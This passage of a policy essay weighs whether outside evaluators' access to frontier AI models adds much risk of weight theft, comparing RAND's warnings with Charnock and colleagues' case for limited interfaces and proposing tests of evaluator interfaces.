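Evaluations could also lower the risk by showing that a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. Anthropic gives its stronger safeguards to models that could be of real help in carrying out the threats it most worries about, and in February it did not require them for Claude Haiku 4.5. If an outside test found that a model was more capable than its developer had thought, the developer might apply stronger safeguards before anyone tried to steal it.

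### A serious exposure or a small addition?

RAND gives the strongest reasons to treat evaluators as a serious theft risk, though it doesn't discuss them directly. Besides proposing limits on who can access the weights, it quotes security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that, with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, a developer shouldn't wait for proof that a particular evaluator is weak, because a patient thief will eventually find a flaw in one of them. Even a small annual chance of theft through each evaluator adds up over many years and many evaluators. RUSI's high theft-risk rating for reading a model's internals also supports this view.

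Charnock and colleagues make the best case that evaluators add little to the risk of theft. They think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that developers can probably reduce the risk with limited interfaces, temporary accounts, contracts and screening. They also note that developers often invite outside testing when no law requires it, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which shares some authors with their paper, concludes that the benefits of on-site work "substantially outweigh the risks".

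Developers' willingness to give evaluators access is weaker evidence that the risk is small than it seems. They have mostly volunteered access that doesn't include the weights, so we can't infer much from their choices about whether handing over a copy would be safe. They may also want good publicity, and they wouldn't bear all the harm if criminals stole a dangerous model.

The two cases differ mainly in whether an evaluator can get a usable copy of the weights. RAND's warnings are mostly about extra copies and direct access, while Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to use interfaces that provide neither. Both could therefore be right, RAND about evaluators who have a copy and Charnock and colleagues about those who don't.

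They would be more likely to disagree about white-box tests, in which an evaluator's code runs next to the weights. The added risk in these tests depends on how well the interface stops that code from extracting the weights. Nobody appears to have published a test in which skilled attackers tried to steal a frontier model's weights through an interface built for evaluators. A developer could hire a team to try this before giving any evaluator access.
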